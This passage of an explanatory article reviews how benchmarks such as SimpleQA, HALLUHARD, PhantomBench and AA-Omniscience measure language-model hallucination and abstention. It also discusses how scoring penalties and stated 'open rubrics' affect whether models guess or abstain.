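Developers publish similar figures in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues use them to compare a small GPT-5 model with the older o4-mini. For their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran the test again, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess when unsure:

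| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| System card | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, plain questions | GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5 mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Repeat, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

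On the plain questions, o4-mini looks slightly better than GPT-5 mini if only accuracy is counted, although it got three-quarters of them wrong. When both models had to guess, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate.

Telling GPT-5 mini to guess raised its right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, only 9 per cent of the extra answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of those it gave without the instruction. Abstaining therefore lost it few right answers, but more than half of the answers it gave when free to abstain were still wrong.

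### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Web search makes SimpleQA far easier. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with search scores 95.1 per cent, which is near the ceiling because an estimated 3 per cent of the test's own data is wrong. The paper's harder test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

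For the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge splits the replies into separate claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. It checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0 per cent of the time on whether the source existed and 87.9 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim. Two humans agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

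In the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, about 30 per cent of claims failed one of these checks. Without search, about 60 per cent did. These are shares of the claims a model makes, so they exclude abstentions and can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis' rate.

Fan and colleagues also found that, in some subject areas, models abstained more often on fabricated items than on obscure real ones. A plausible reason is that a model may recognize the title of a little-cited paper without having learned what the paper found. Similarly, an assistant might be more likely to abstain when asked for the birthday of the invented Maren Tolquist than for that of a real but minor author.

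Jung and Gonen seem to disagree, because they conclude from *PhantomBench* that invented names can stand in for rare real ones. However, the correlation behind this conclusion would be just as high if every abstention rate were 20 points higher for invented names. Invented names can therefore help rank models by their caution about obscure subjects, but they may make all models look more cautious than they are.

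Jung and Gonen invented technical terms by replacing about half the words of a real term, sometimes with a blend of two words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events and other entities, they joined a common phrase such as "Battle for" to a rarer one such as "Wagner". Two people rated the invented terms as no less plausible or specific than rare real terms. They rated the invented entities as equally plausible but less specific than real ones, so a model may treat "Methods in Intelligent Human" somewhat differently from the name of a real conference. Nearly half of the 62,411 concepts come from a single medical dataset.

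Six widely used open models treated the invented concepts as real in 16.2 per cent of cases when asked whether the concepts existed, and gave a substantive answer in 33.4 per cent when asked what the concepts meant. Larger models, reasoning models and models specialized in medicine or law were often no better at abstaining than smaller general ones.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, but it is compatible with the results of Fan and colleagues, who found that models often cite a real source for something it doesn't say. Readers will miss this error if they only check that the source exists. One of Fan and colleagues' examples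 is a claim that the SimpleQA paper covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so they favour guessing, as a binary reward does in training. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

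"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Only WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests out of 10, gave any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench's grading instructions suggest a lower score for an unhelpful reply, such as an abstention (3 or 4), than for a fair reply with factual errors (5 or 6).

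At least one prominent ranking now penalizes wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15 per cent of the company's main index, with 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for 1 minus the hallucination rate. This scoring discourages many guesses, but a short calculation shows that it can also penalize right answers.

Suppose a model with Fable 5.1's results, about 680 right answers, 220 wrong ones and 100 abstentions, correctly answers 10 of the questions on which it used to abstain. Its accuracy rises by 1 point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 220/320 to 220/310, or from 68.8 to 71.0 per cent, which subtracts 0.11. The model's score falls slightly because the 10 right answers reduce the denominator of the hallucination rate while the number of wrong answers stays the same. A fixed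 penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this flaw.

### Choosing a penalty for a confidence threshold

The three-way rewards used in reinforcement learning can also score a finished model. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right, p, is above L/(1 + L). To put this threshold at t, the designer of the test sets L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 0.5/0.5 = 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 0.9/0.1 = 9. These are the expected scores for answering, p − L(1 − p):

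| Chance of being right | t = 0, L = 0 | t = 0.5, L = 1 | t = 0.75, L = 3 | t = 0.9, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer at the first three settings and abstain at the last. An equivalent scoring rule gives 0 points for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold, so an abstention earns 0.75 points at a threshold of 0.75.

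Artificial Analysis' net score and a score in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, cited by Kalai and colleagues, both use L = 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50 per cent confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than none but not right for every use. For example, inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing what an acronym stands for.

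### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adapt to a penalty that the prompt doesn't state. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in each question. If the penalty L is 1, the prompt could add that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. Existing benchmarks could keep their questions and add only this instruction. A model could then guess when the penalty is zero and abstain more readily when it is high.

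They tried this on SimpleQA with four models from late 2025 or earlier. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first, and otherwise it abstains. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the results were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
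| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the reported scores with and without a penalty.)

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 points and its right answers by 7. Most users would probably welcome this, but a ranking by accuracy would place GPT-5 lower with the check than without it.

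The next table gives the average scores with a penalty of 1, and with no penalty when the prompt told the model to guess:

| Model | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 1, stated, with check | L = 0, stated | L = 0, stated, better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
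| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Stating the penalty raised all four scores even without the check, so the models adjusted their behaviour. Kalai and colleagues emphasize that, with an open rubric, their method improved scores at every penalty, including zero. But they used a different method at zero. Abstaining is pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single technique helps under all the rules.

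The check also improved all four scores when the test applied a penalty of 1 without telling the model, so a developer would have a reason to adopt the check even when the penalty is hidden. Stating the penalty also lets the test measure whether a model can change its threshold on request.

The models did this badly at higher thresholds. They nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had always abstained. When told to answer only if they were more than 75 per cent likely to be right, they were right on fewer than 75 per cent of the questions they answered.

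### Whether better scoring would change the models

Developers can penalize wrong answers during training without waiting for better tests, as the reinforcement learning experiments with three-way rewards did. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores, so a technique that lowers accuracy is hard to adopt even when it works. The consistency check is a good example of such a technique. However, some developers now accept this loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon abstained on, or only partly answered, more than a third of the AA-Omniscience questions and still led Artificial Analysis's main index when it came out. It has since lost that lead to Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

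A more serious difficulty is that the penalty rule, like three-way rewards, depends on the model's estimate of p. If a model is 95 per cent confident in answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose 3 points per question on average. A test with several stated penalties can at least expose this overconfidence, as the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 did, and developers can then train against it. Kalai and colleagues add that judging whether one knows an answer can be easier than knowing it. A small model that knows no Māori can abstain on a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be.

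Testing calibration alone would not be enough. Humanity's Last Exam reports how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy, but a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0 per cent would have no calibration error.

How strongly public tests influence training is also uncertain. Kalai and colleagues plausibly assert that developers optimize for these tests, but their experiment uses finished models, so it doesn't show that changing the scoring changes training. The evidence from AA-Omniscience is mixed. The best net score rose from slightly above zero to 54 in about a year, which is consistent with developers responding to the test, but models also learned more facts in that time. Claude Opus 5, released about eight months after the test, had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor.

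Open rubrics may also teach a model to abstain only when it sees a rubric, just as the model in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* came to depend on an instruction in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Someone who asks an assistant when Maren Tolquist was born is unlikely to say how harmful a wrong date would be, so the assistant has to infer it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each context could measure this ability, though they note that different harms are difficult to assess.
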